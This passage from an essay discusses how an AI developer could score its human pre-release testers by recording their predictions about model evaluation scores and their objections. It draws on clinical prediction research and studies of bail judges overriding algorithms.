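A company most needs to know its own testers' equivalents of the example's 60% and 15%, and it can learn them only by keeping records. Grove and Meehl point out that a clinic can check a prediction method by having a trainee or clerk tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. A developer would have to record every tester's view of every release, including approvals, not just the warnings people later remember.

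Releases are too rare for this to work quickly. A company with five releases a year would have about five faulty ones in 20 years at the example's rate. Its testers would have objected to three of those and to about 14 sound releases, and most of the testers would have left by then.

Smaller predictions give results sooner. Before the evaluation scores arrive, each tester could predict, for each of 30 traits, whether the new model will score better or worse than the old one. With five releases a year, each tester would make 150 predictions. Someone who guessed would get 86 or more right only about 4% of the time. Scores on similar traits tend to rise and fall together, though, so the company should ask for a somewhat better record than that.

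This method rewards testers who can anticipate the metrics, which is a serious flaw because the most valuable tester may be the one who notices what no metric covers. To credit that person, the company also has to record how often a new test written in response to a tester's objection confirmed the fault. The two records could differ a great deal for the same person, and the second would grow slowly, perhaps by a few cases a year.

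Scoring testers may not make them better. Neumann and colleagues' 2022 review of earlier experiments notes that telling people how their predictions turned out mostly made their later predictions less accurate. The records are mainly for managers, who need to know whose objections deserve a longer check. Without them, managers are likely to listen to the most senior or most confident tester, but among the bail judges, neither experience nor the number of overrides identified the few who did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit every group of decision makers, because a policy's effect depends on their skill.
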